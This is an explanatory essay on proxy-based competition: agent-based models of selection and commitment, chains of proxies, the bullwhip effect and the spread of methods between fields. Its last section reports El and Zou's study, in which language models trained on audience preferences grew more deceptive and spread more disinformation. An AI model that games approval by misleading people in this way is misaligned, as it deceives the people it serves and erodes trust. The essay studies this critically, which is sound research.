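Many scientists care about doing good research, and some publish less for the sake of work they believe in. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation leaves out this motive, but Braganza (2022) added it to a simulation of selection in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*. His agents compete on a proxy and can lose their posts, but they also get satisfaction from serving the goal.

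He argues that this motive matters more for whole institutions than for single firms. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt, which limits how bad its metrics can get. No similar process removes an entire academic system or market economy, so any limit has to come from people inside it who care about its purpose.

### Practices as directions

In this agent-based model, a practice is any way of working that people can pass on, such as a lab's methods or a company's sales routine. Braganza represents each practice as a direction between two axes, one for the proxy and one for the goal. The *goal angle*, γ, is the angle between the axes, and an agent's *practice angle*, θ, is its distance from the proxy axis. An agent with effort e produces

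goal value = cos(γ − θ) · e

proxy value = cos(θ) · e.

If γ is 0°, working for the proxy is the same as working for the goal. At 90°, work aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it harms the goal. Braganza suspects that γ is often closer to 90° than to 0° in complex social systems, because they offer more ways to game a measure.

Most of his runs set γ to 45°, which makes the proxy imperfect but useful. The table shows the results of an effort of 10 at this angle.

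| Practice | Practice angle | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully proxy-oriented | 0° | 10 | 7.1 |
| Halfway | 22.5° | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Fully goal-oriented | 45° | 7.1 | 10 |

Selection depends only on the proxy value. The level of competition, c, is the fraction of agents who are losing at any moment, so at c = 0.9 only the top tenth are safe. The *survival threshold* is the proxy value that separates winners from losers.

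Suppose 50 agents are fully proxy-oriented, 50 are fully goal-oriented, all make an effort of 10, and c is 0.5. The goal-oriented agents all fall below the threshold, although they contribute the most to the goal. If each of them has a 10 percent chance of losing its post, proxy-oriented newcomers replace about five of them in the first step. Once all 50 have been replaced, the average proxy value has risen from 8.5 to 10 and the average goal value has fallen from 8.5 to 7.1.

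A goal-oriented agent could keep up by working harder, but an effort of e has a cost of e²/t, where t is the agent's talent. Matching a proxy value of 10 takes an effort of 14.1, which raises the cost for an agent of average talent (t = 10) from 10 to 20. To keep the cost at 10, the agent would need a talent of 20. Practically no agent has that much talent in the main runs, where the standard deviation of talent is 1.

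### Deciding and selecting

Each time step has two phases. In the *decision phase*, the agents take turns in random order to adjust their effort. An agent looks at everyone's current proxy values, considers eleven possible changes to its own effort, from −10 to +10, and picks the one that maximizes

g × goal value + prospect − effort cost.

The number g is the strength of the agent's commitment to the goal. *Prospect* is what the agent gets from its competitive position, and Braganza takes its formula from prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. It equals the agent's distance from the survival threshold raised to the power 0.88, with losses counting 2.25 times as much as gains. Being 3 points above the threshold is therefore worth about 2.6, and being 3 points below it is worth about −5.9.

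In the *evolution phase*, each losing agent loses its post with probability p (0.1 in the main runs). A randomly chosen winner then trains a replacement, who inherits the winner's practice angle with a small random change, typically about 2°. Competition can keep talented people in the system, but newcomers do not inherit talent, so only practices accumulate from one generation to the next.

With 100 agents and a c of 0.6, about six posts change hands at each step. Effort can change a lot in a single step, while the population's practices take much longer to shift.

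### How much competition is best?

Braganza first ran the model for 100 steps without commitment to the goal (g = 0). Average goal value was highest when competition (c) was about 0.6. With little competition, agents have no reason to work hard. As competition increases, they work harder to stay above the threshold, but practices drift toward the proxy faster. When competition is very intense, many agents are so far below the threshold that they give up.

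Goal-oriented agents respond the most to competition. When it is mild, they work especially hard to make up for their less competitive practices, so they contribute a lot to the goal. When it is intense, they are among the first to give up, even if they are talented, and the field loses much of their work before they leave.

Discouragement accounts for most of the peak. With selection switched off, the best level of competition is still about 0.7. Braganza notes that experiments on contests have found similar patterns, which he did not design the model to reproduce. These include highest effort at moderate competition and a split between people who try hard and people who barely try. This match supports his account of effort but provides little evidence about how practices evolve.

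The peak also depends on the shape of the prospect formula. When Braganza made prospect proportional to the distance from the threshold and let winners reproduce in proportion to their proxy values, the hill-shaped relation between competition and effort disappeared. The figure of 0.6 therefore depends on one psychological assumption and is not a suitable target for institutions.

With commitment set to g = 1 and 10,000 steps, the best level of competition falls to about 0.2. But both the agents' motives and the length of the run have changed. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives an intermediate figure for g = 1 and only 100 steps, where competition above about 0.4 brought no further gain for the goal. So about half of the fall seems to come from commitment, presumably because committed agents need less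 pressure to work, and half from the longer run.

In that intermediate case, proxy value was highest at a competition level of about 0.6. An administrator who set competition to maximize the proxy would therefore make it too intense. The mismatch is larger when the proxy is worse. At a γ of 90° and without commitment, proxy value is still highest at about 0.6, but goal value is highest with much less competition.

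### Why the drift stops

Without commitment to the goal, nothing in the model stops practices from becoming fully proxy-oriented, as they did in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. With commitment (g = 1), the drift stops earlier, and the average practice angle settles above zero at about the same value for every level of competition.

Braganza's explanation is that agents whose practices do almost nothing for the goal get less satisfaction from their work. Although they can produce proxy value with less effort than anyone else, they don't work as hard, so they lose to agents who care about what they are doing.

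A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose every agent has a talent of 10 and each point of proxy value is always worth 1, however far the agent is from the threshold. The best effort is then

e = 5 × [cos(θ) + g cos(45° − θ)].

| Practice angle | Proxy value if g = 0 | Effort if g = 1 | Proxy value if g = 1 | Goal value if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
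| 11.25° | 4.8 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 4.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 2.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Without commitment, the fully proxy-oriented agent has the highest proxy value, so selection pushes practices to 0°. With commitment, the agent at 11.25° wins because its extra effort more than makes up for its slightly less competitive practice. Doubling g to 2 would move the winning angle to about 15°, and halving g to 0.5 would move it to about 7°.

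In this account, commitment limits the damage by making people work harder. It does not require anyone to refuse to game the proxy, and in the main model nobody can, because agents inherit their practices and choose only their effort.

Practices also depend on how much agents value competitive success. If each proxy point in the simplified version were worth 9 instead of 1, perhaps because losing a post had become much more serious, the winning angle would be only about 2°. The effect of commitment depends on its strength relative to the stakes, so raising the stakes changes practices in the same way as weakening commitment.

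### Lock-in

Braganza calls it *lock-in* when a system stays oriented toward the proxy even though everyone in it knows and values the goal. As examples, he cites journal rankings and standardized tests, which persist despite widespread dissatisfaction.

As an example from the table above, suppose selection has brought all agents to 11.25°, where each has a goal value of 7.5. If they all moved to 45°, each agent's goal value would rise to 8.5 and each would work slightly less. None would fall behind, because the threshold would drop along with everyone's proxy value. But if one agent moved alone, its proxy value would fall from 8.9 to 6.0 while the threshold stayed the same.

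In the main model, part of the lock-in comes from the rule that agents can't change their practices. Braganza therefore also ran a version in which agents choose both practice and effort at every step. The equilibrium practice angle roughly doubled, meaning that practices were oriented much less toward the proxy, and the population reached this equilibrium almost immediately.

The simplified version explains the doubling. An agent with g = 1 that can choose its practice picks 22.5°, where a unit of effort brings the most combined benefit from proxy and goal. Under selection, which rewards only proxy value, practice settles halfway between that direction and the proxy axis. The ratio is exactly two for any γ and g if each proxy point has a constant value. In Braganza's model the value varies, so the ratio is approximate.

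Some lock-in remains even when agents can choose freely. Agents who choose 22.5° would serve the goal better if they all moved to about 34°, but any agent who moved alone would lose proxy value. Braganza expects real professions to fall between the two versions of his model, since people learn most of their methods from others but can change some of them.

Past winners may strengthen lock-in further. Successful scientists largely decide what counts as good science, and they have reasons to defend the criteria by which they succeeded. Braganza discusses this, but his simulation keeps the proxy fixed.

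The model also implies that the gains from a temporary reform, such as a campaign that improves everyone's methods for a few years, would fade after it ended. Even when all agents started with fully goal-oriented practices, they drifted toward the proxy, provided that inheritance was imperfect enough for new practices to appear.

The model of authors and reviewers by Liu and colleagues has two stable outcomes, so temporary support can have a lasting effect, but the support may have to be very large. With the earlier 40 percent threshold for authors, if every volunteer reviews quickly, an institution would have to pay for careful reviews of more than 60 percent of papers to make exploratory research the better choice. This calculation assumes that the extra reviewers do not come from the existing volunteers. Neither model provides evidence about whether real fields have one stable outcome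 or two.

### Which assumptions matter?

Braganza varied the parameters one at a time, then did the same from other starting values in more than 100 further runs. The quality of the proxy, γ, and the strength of commitment, g, determined where practices ended up. The level of competition and the chance that a loser is removed mainly determined how quickly practices got there.

This seems plausible, given how he defines competition. At a c of 0.9, nine times as many posts change hands at each step as at a c of 0.1, so practices evolve faster. But proxy-oriented winners replace losers at every value of c, and c does not change which practice produces the most proxy value for a given agent. The stakes of losing might change that, as the simplified version suggests, but c measures how many agents lose, not how serious the consequences are for them.

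Practices still stopped short of full proxy orientation when Braganza changed the model. In one version, he replaced the prospect formula with a reward of 1 for winners and −1 for losers, which may suit companies or laboratories better than individuals. In others, he let winners reproduce in proportion to their proxy values, with and without a linear prospect formula.

He adds that this fits the low but steady statistical power of published studies better than Smaldino and McElreath's simulation does. But a field where selection has hardly any effect would look the same as one that had reached equilibrium, so the data do not favor his explanation in particular.

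### Does commitment survive competition?

All these tests keep g fixed during a run. If competition weakened people's commitment, that would change both where practices end up and how fast they get there.

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants among the experiments. Most designs measured cheating, charitable donations or generosity to other participants. On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

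The true effects varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a normal distribution, competition would improve behavior in roughly 30 percent of such designs. A fixed g is therefore a reasonable first approximation for brief competition between strangers. None of these experiments could show how competition over a decades-long career affects someone's motives.

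Rewards may also undermine motivation directly. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, reviewed the psychological literature and found strong evidence of this for simple tasks that people were already keen to do. Economic studies found the same effect for a wider range of behavior, in settings where the parties' interests conflicted. Professionals who chose their work because they believe in it have motivation like that of the people in the psychological studies, but their tasks are less simple.

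Selection could also change who is committed. This cannot happen in Braganza's main runs, where every agent has the same g, but the simplified version suggests how it might. With a γ of 45° and a practice angle of 0°, a committed agent produces a proxy value of 8.5 and an indifferent one 5, so competition would favor committed agents. With a γ of 135°, where working for the proxy harms the goal, the committed agent cuts its effort and produces only 1.5, while the indifferent one still produces 5. Competition would then remove the committed agents.

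Braganza found a similar effect across the whole system. When γ is above 90°, adding commitment can lower the average proxy value while helping the goal, so anyone who judges the system by its proxy would conclude that commitment makes things worse.

He also warns that AI systems used to optimize proxies may lack such moral constraints. In his model, replacing committed people with agents that pursue only the proxy would amount to setting g to zero, removing the only force that stops the drift.

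### Ten agents or five hundred

Braganza varied the number of agents from 10 to 500. Small populations differed more from run to run, but the average practice angle at equilibrium was about the same. This does not show that the number of optimizers is irrelevant, because of what the test holds constant.

The model sets competition as a fraction of the population, so each agent faces the same pressure in a small population as in a large one. At a c of 0.6 and a p of 0.1, an average of 6 percent of agents lose their posts at each step, which is 0.6 agents out of 10 or 30 out of 500. Total effort, however, is about 50 times as large in the population of 500, because every agent brings its own talent and capacity for work. Comparing many weak optimizers with one strong one would require dividing a fixed total among different numbers of agents.

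Having many agents instead of one makes little difference in this model, because the goal values add up. A hundred fully proxy-oriented agents, each with a talent of 10 and an effort of 10, produce a total proxy value of 1,000 and a total goal value of 707, at a total cost of 1,000. One such agent with a talent of 1,000 and an effort of 1,000 produces the same totals at the same cost. This equality follows from the formulas and is not evidence about whether real optimizers combine in this way. Unlike Manheim's threshold models, this model has no shared limit that the agents' combined effort could exceed. It also has no common resource that they could exhaust.

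The damage in these formulas is also limited. With a γ of 45°, a fully proxy-oriented agent achieves 71 percent of the goal value that the same effort could have produced, whether that effort is 10 or 10,000.

A single strong optimizer would face no selection in this model, since an agent can lose only by ranking below others. In the main version, a larger population also doesn't give more extreme winners more influence, because the program picks parents at random from all the winners. The best of 500 agents is no more likely to train a newcomer than one that barely passed the threshold. Smaldino and McElreath's rule, which picks the highest earner from a sample, would apply more selection pressure if the sample were larger.

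Population size would matter if the number of secure posts were fixed. With ten secure posts, c would be 0.5 for 20 agents and 0.9 for 100. The added competition would speed up the drift toward the proxy, and at some point more agents would give up than work harder.

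## What happens to a goal as it passes through a chain or network of proxies?

In the models so far, each proxy stands in directly for the goal, but in large organizations a proxy often stands in only for another proxy. A ministry that wants good research may judge universities by a national assessment. Each university then judges its departments by a measure that predicts the assessment result, and each department judges its researchers by a measure that predicts the department's score. Each step is reasonable, but the measure used to judge researchers is several steps removed from good research.

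### Many good measures in a row

In the simplest model of such a chain, each measure is a noisy copy of the one before. Put the goal G and all the measures on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r be the correlation between neighbors. Then

M₁ = rG + √(1 − r²) ξ₁

M₂ = rM₁ + √(1 − r²) ξ₂

and so on, where the ξ terms are independent, normally distributed errors. Substituting the first line into the second gives

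M₂ = r²G + r√(1 − r²) ξ₁ + √(1 − r²) ξ₂.

Because every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the number in front of G is the measure's correlation with the goal. Each further link multiplies that correlation by r, so after n links it is rⁿ. If r is 0.9, the last measure correlates with the goal at 0.59 after five links and at 0.35 after ten. Keeping the correlation at 0.9 over ten links would require an r of about 0.99 at each link.

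The table's third column gives the average goal value of the highest-scoring option among 100 options. Choosing by the goal itself would give an average of 2.5.

| Links | Correlation with goal | Goal value of best-scoring option | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.5 | −0.63 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.9 | −1 |

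Selecting by the last measure still raises the goal value on average, but it takes far more searching than selecting by the first. Choosing the best of ten options by the first measure gives an average goal value of about 1.4. Matching that with the tenth measure would require searching more than 15,000 options.

The last column does not assume that the errors are independent. Two links of 0.9 can then give any overall correlation between 0.62 and 1. The overall correlation is lowest when every link errs in the same direction, for example because each body prefers something slightly easier to count than what the body above it counts. In Braganza's angles, a correlation of 0.9 is a turn of about 26°. Four such turns in the same direction add up to more than 90°, so the last measure is negatively correlated with the goal. Independent errors are more like turns in random directions, which partly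 cancel.

Dependence can also help, because if every body ignores the same feature, all the damage occurs at the first link.

The multiplication rule holds even if the errors aren't normal, but the figures for selection hold only if they are. If even one link has power-law errors and the goal is normal, the last measure also has a heavy tail. Very strong selection then brings the average goal value back toward that of a random choice, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang found for a single proxy. So the worst link determines what happens under extreme selection, however good the other links are.

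The correlation after five links is 0.59 even before anyone starts optimizing or gaming a proxy. If optimization pressure then weakens every link from 0.9 to 0.8, a change that might go unnoticed at any one link, the correlation falls to 0.33.

### Control loss in hierarchies

Economists have long studied a similar loss inside firms. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control loss accumulates across the levels of a firm's hierarchy and limits how large the firm can grow.

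In a simple version of the argument, each manager in a firm supervises five people, and each level carries out only 90 percent of what the level above intends. Each worker at the bottom is paid 0.6 and would produce 1 if their effort fully served the top manager's aims. The table ignores managers' pay.

| Levels below the top | Workers at the bottom | Useful share of their work | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
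| 1 | 5 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 81% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 125 | 73% | 16 |
| 4 | 625 | 66% | 35 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | −30 |

The useful share falls exactly as the correlation does in the chain, because both models multiply by 0.9 at each step. The firm does best with four levels. A fifth would multiply the workforce by five, but each worker would then produce slightly less than the wage.

The number of levels grows much more slowly than the number of people. A hierarchy of this kind needs only one more level to go from 625 workers to 3,125, so a large organization doesn't necessarily distort a goal much more than a medium-sized one. It would distort the goal more if each manager also supervised fewer people, since the same workforce would then need more levels.

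The fixed 10 percent loss is an assumption, and the economist Calvo and a coauthor later showed that whether control loss limits a firm's size depends on how supervision works. If employees can't tell when someone is checking their performance, the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size. If they can tell, loss of control may limit it, because an employee who knows when the checks will come can neglect the work the rest of the time. A supervisor in the same position can neglect the supervising, so the slack can spread down the hierarchy.

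### The bullwhip effect

Supply chains are a well-studied case of distortion that grows from stage to stage. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang analyzed why orders often vary much more than sales, and why the variation grows with distance from the customer, which they called the bullwhip effect. Chen and colleagues quantified the effect in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000).

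Suppose a shop wants enough stock to cover L weeks of sales and estimates weekly sales by averaging the last p weeks. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in its target stock. If it sold Dₜ this week, its order is

Dₜ + (L/p)(Dₜ − Dₜ₋ₚ).

When sales go up, the shop orders more to replace what it sold and more again to build up its stock. If weekly sales vary randomly around a stable average, the variance of its orders divided by the variance of its sales is

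1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With two weeks of stock and a five-week average, this ratio is 2.12. The same rule can be extended to a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, in two versions. In the first, each sees only the orders it receives. In the second, each sees the shop's sales and bases its target stock on them. The table gives the variance of each stage's orders as a multiple of the variance of sales.

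| Stage | Sees only orders | Sees the shop's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 37.7 | 9.3 |

When stages don't share information, each one amplifies fluctuations that earlier stages have already amplified. Sharing information removes most of this amplification because each stage then adds only its own reaction to changes in sales. Some amplification remains because every stage still reacts to random changes in recent sales. If they all knew that average sales were stable, they would keep their target stock constant and there would be no amplification.

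The example also shows why independence matters in the correlation chain. Each stage's orders correlate at 0.96 or more with the orders or sales it responds to. If the errors were independent, the factory's orders would correlate with the shop's sales at about 0.89. The actual correlation is 0.63, because all four stages overreact to the same changes.

This distortion comes from treating orders as if they were demand. It isn't a Goodhart effect, because no stage is trying to make its orders as large as possible, and the orders are right on average. A factory that knew everyone's ordering rule could work backward from its own orders to the shop's sales, which would be impossible if each stage had added independent noise.

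Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang describe another cause of the bullwhip effect that is much closer to a Goodhart effect. Orders stop being a good proxy for need when a factory uses them to allocate scarce goods. Suppose two shops each need 50 units, but the factory has only 80 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 50, each gets 40. If one orders 100 instead, it gets about 53. If both order 100, each gets 40 again, but the factory receives orders for 200 units when the shops need only 100.

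### When selection from above limits the damage

All these chains get worse with length because nothing corrects errors at the lower levels. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that many real hierarchies do correct such errors. They call Goodhart effects in general *proxy failure*, and describe hierarchies in which one level's proxy becomes the next level's goal.

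In their example, a company wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department adopts revenue as its goal and judges its staff by the number of phone calls they make. The staff can raise that number by keeping calls short, even when a longer conversation would be more likely to end in a sale.

That failure reduces revenue, which gives the department's managers a reason to find and stop it. If the department inflates its revenue with an accounting trick, the company's profit suffers, so senior management has a reason to intervene. If senior management does nothing, the company may go bankrupt. Braganza, one of the article's authors, had already described bankruptcy as a limit on bad metrics. John and colleagues call this a *proxy cascade*, because the limit at the top carries down to the proxies at every lower level.

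They contrast this with the story of the Soviet nail factory, which they describe as apocryphal. In their version, planners then switched to rewarding weight, so the factory made a single immense nail. A company that had to sell the nail would not have made it.

The argument is sound, but the limit can be very loose. Suppose a company could earn 20 and short calls cost it 5. It still earns 15 and survives, unless a competitor without the problem can undercut it. If all its competitors count calls too, the market has no better company to select. John and colleagues themselves suggest that persistent proxy failure may mean that the pressures against it are weak, and that markets may not have had time to punish new forms of gaming.

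Some of their own examples show how much the market can fail to prevent. At Wells Fargo, strong sales incentives led staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge. Another large bank rewarded branch managers for customer satisfaction and was soon rewarding some of its least profitable branches.

The cascade also requires the level above to lose something when the level below games its proxy. The sales department loses because short calls bring in less revenue. But scientific journals and the researchers who publish in them both benefit from a high impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles, so both gain if the number is inflated. One of the commentaries published with the article calls this *proxy complementarity*. In the chain from ministry to researcher, a university that the ministry judges by citations has little reason to stop its departments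 from inflating them.

This suggests testing any given link by checking whether gaming at the lower level raises or lowers the upper level's own metric. The upper level has a reason to stop the gaming only if it lowers that metric.

### When the higher level has a proxy of its own

Even an effective cascade only aligns the lower levels with whatever the top level selects for. Markets select companies by profit, which is a proxy for how much good a company does. John and colleagues point out that profit leaves out harm to third parties, such as damage to the climate. A tax on emissions can include some of that harm in the price, which improves the proxy at the top instead of policing each level below.

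In such cases, the cascade can make things worse. Suppose a sales team can earn 10 for the company by selling something customers value at 10 more than its price, or 12 by misleading them into a purchase that leaves them 5 worse off. A careless company may never notice the second option, but one whose internal measures all track profit accurately will find and choose it. Better control inside the company therefore leaves customers worse off.

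John and colleagues call it *proxy appropriation* when a higher level makes use of a failure at a lower one. They illustrate it with the sweetener aspartame. Sweetness evolved as a proxy for nutritional value, but aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar and provides few calories. This is a success for people who want to eat less sugar, but a fast-food company that designs its products around addictive eating exploits the same kind of weakness for profit.

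The two cases have the same structure and differ only in whose goal the failure serves. John and colleagues therefore stress that whether something counts as proxy failure depends on which level's goal one has in mind. They reject the idea that the higher level's goal is automatically the right one, and say that profit should arguably be subordinate to individual people's goals.

In their reply to the commentaries, they also distinguish *open* proxy failure, in which the proxy was poor to begin with, from *closed* proxy failure, in which optimizing the proxy makes it worse. The original loss in the correlation chain is open, and the drop from 0.9 to 0.8 at each link is closed. Relying more heavily on a proxy may still help in the open case but tends to make a closed failure worse.

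None of this is a formal model. John and colleagues write that existing models are specific to their fields and that it is unclear what a unified one would look like. The cascade plausibly explains why long chains in companies don't always end in the collapse that the correlation model suggests, but it comes with no estimate of how much loss each level prevents.

### How methods spread between fields

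In a network, practices and standards can also spread between groups that have no authority over one another. *Interdisciplinarity Can Aid the Spread of Better Methods Between Scientific Communities* (Smaldino and O'Connor, 2022) simulates this for research methods. The goal is useful knowledge, and the proxy is the credit scientists get from reviewers, who may come from another field.

The motivating case is magnitude-based inference, a statistical method that became popular in sports science after 2006. Its inventors distributed it as spreadsheets, so people could use it without understanding it, and its high rate of false positives made small studies easier to publish. Statisticians rejected the method, but reviewers in sports science kept approving it. Statistics reviewers at one journal turned down the inventors' defense of the method, and sports science reviewers at another accepted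 it.

The model starts with a single field, in which each scientist uses either an adequate method worth 1 or a superior method worth 1 + δ. A reviewer has a *competence* ω, the ability to tell how good a method is, and a *bias* α toward the method the reviewer uses. The credit for a piece of work is

(1 − α) × [ω × method's value + (1 − ω) × field's average] + α × match,

where the match is 1 if the author and reviewer use the same method and 0 otherwise. Scientists tend to copy colleagues who get more credit. If p is the share of the field that already uses the superior method, it spreads when

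δ > α(1 − 2p) / ((1 − α)ω).

The bias helps whichever method is more common, so a better method can fail just because it is new. The table shows how common the better method must already be to spread further when it is worth three times as much as the adequate one (δ = 2).

| Reviewers | Bias | Competence | Share of users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly biased | 0.8 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Fairly open-minded | 0.2 | 0.5 | Any |
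| Less competent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30% |
| More competent | 0.5 | 0.8 | Any |

Smaldino and O'Connor then link two fields of 100 scientists each. In the first, 95 percent use the adequate method, and reviewers are too biased or incompetent for the superior method to spread. In the second, 95 percent use the superior method. A reviewer comes from the other field with probability c, and a scientist considers copying someone from the other field with probability m.

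Moderate contact of either kind was enough for the superior method to take over in the first field. The two kinds of contact added to each other's effect, and copying had the stronger effect. The superior method took over with less contact when its advantage was larger.

The formulas show why copying has such a strong effect. Suppose the first field is strongly biased, the second is fairly open-minded, and δ is 2. If nobody copies outsiders, about 35 percent of reviews have to come from the second field before the superior method earns more credit in the first. But a typical scientist earns a credit of about 1 in the first field and about 2.5 in the second, so anyone in the first field who looks at the second will almost certainly switch. A rough calculation from the copying rule suggests that copying alone is enough if scientists look at the other field about one time in six.

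This assumes that scientists can compare credit across fields on a single scale. A sports scientist may not see a statistician's success as a reason to change methods, especially if sports science hiring committees count only publications in the field's own journals. Smaldino and O'Connor acknowledge that some fields have such norms, which can block this kind of contact.

The second field does not have to be especially competent or open-minded. In the simulations, the superior method also spread when both fields were equally biased or equally incompetent, as long as it was already established in one of them, which could have happened by accident.

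This is also their argument against merging all fields into one. A new method used by 5 percent of a single large, biased community would die out. Separate fields give it a chance to become the majority method in one field and then spread to the others.

### When the worse method spreads

Contact between fields can also spread worse methods. Smaldino and O'Connor constructed a worst case in which nobody in either field can judge methods. Reviewers in the first field reward only their own adequate method, and those in the second rate everything equally. The adequate method then spread to the second field and displaced a better one, mainly through reviews from the first field, whose reviewers were the only ones with a preference. Some competence or some bias in the second field prevented this, so a bias toward a field's own methods can keep better methods out of one field but protect them in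 another.

Productivity matters more in practice than in Smaldino and O'Connor's main simulations, where good methods take no more work than bad ones. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, by contrast, careless labs outcompete others because they publish more. Smaldino and O'Connor conclude that if the worse method let its users publish enough extra papers to earn more credit overall, contact would spread that method. In their model, this would even increase total knowledge, because they give every paper a positive value. But they point out that work based on poor methods may be worse than nothing, in which case the spread of the worse method would do net harm.

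The model also covers only methods that reviewers can see. When researchers select which results to report, or invent a hypothesis after seeing the data, the published paper usually doesn't show it, so neither colleagues nor outside reviewers can penalize it.

Two linked fields are the smallest network, so these simulations can't show how a network's shape affects what spreads. No known simulation from 2025 or 2026 follows a proxy through a larger network, but the formulas suggest that shape would matter. Suppose the biased field has ten neighbors and draws its outside reviewers equally from all of them. One neighbor is open-minded and uses the superior method, while the other nine use the adequate method and are as biased as the field. Even if outsiders wrote every review, the superior method would still earn less credit than the adequate one, because nine out of ten reviewers would share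 the field's bias.

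## What happens when the competitors are language models?

The agents in the simulations above follow rules researchers wrote, so a single assumption about effort or inheritance can decide the result. Nobody writes such rules for language models, so researchers have to observe how they behave under pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and checked whether their texts became less honest.

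### Training on an audience's choices

In each of three settings, a model writes a short text from a factual source: a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. Its instructions are to be as persuasive as possible while staying faithful to the source.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character reads two texts, writes down its thoughts, and picks the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for, or the post it would like.

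El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two texts from the same source and trains on the one that most of the audience prefers. In *text feedback*, it also learns to predict the audience's written thoughts. Each setting had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The goal here is persuasion that does not mislead, and the proxy is the audience's choice. To measure the damage, El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, answer yes-or-no questions about each text. The questions were whether a sales pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive commercial practice, whether a speech used charged populist phrases such as "take back", and whether a post encouraged harmful or illegal acts.

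It also checked speeches and posts for "disinformation", meaning here any figure not in the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. El and Zou labeled 20 texts by hand for each question and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them, except for harmful encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

### What the percentages measure

El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behavior.

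The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a gain of 6.3 means the trained model's pitches won 56.3 percent of contests against the untrained model's. Every customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise. The increases in bad content are percentages of base rates that are often low.

The sales and election figures also combine results from different versions of the models. The table shows the results for each version that contributed to the headline figures.

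| Setting | Model and method | Win rate | Type of content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% |
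| | | | Populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | | Harmful encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Deceptive marketing rose 14.0 percent, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. Disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Where the pattern failed

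Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Their win rate rose to between 52 and 53 percent under both methods, while the share of posts with invented figures fell from 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent under one method and 5.5 percent under the other. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 and 40 percent under the two methods, but the pitches won barely more than half their contests, so the added deception hardly helped, if the increase was more than noise.

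El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training raised win rates about as much as before, or more, but the side effects were weaker on most measures. The table averages the relative changes over both models and both methods.

| Type of content | Audience of characters | Audience of demographic profiles |
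|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29% | +18% |
| Populist language | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |
| Harmful encouragement | +22% | −6% |

Of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of content, 18 got worse with the characters and 13 with the profiles. El and Zou suggest that populist language and exaggerated marketing appeal to most people, while invented figures may work only on audiences with particular worldviews and experiences.

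El and Zou also tested one trained model's sales pitches on 38 people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 56.2 percent of 925 choices. The simulated audience had therefore predicted real preferences quite well. But the participants may have liked the pitches for reasons other than deception, so this does not show that people reward it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can also draw on outside knowledge and penalize false claims.

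### Is competition responsible?

El and Zou attribute the damage to competition, but their design can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of pressure to please an audience. During training, both texts come from the same model, so it competes only with itself. During testing, its opponent is the untrained model, which never changes. There are always two competitors. The study also lacks a control in which a model trains equally hard without a rival, for example on ratings of one text at a time.

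A single optimizer maximizing the audience's approval could produce all of these results, much as a chatbot can learn to exploit its reward model. The study is good evidence that an audience's choice can be a poor proxy for honest persuasion, but it does not isolate any effect of having many optimizers.

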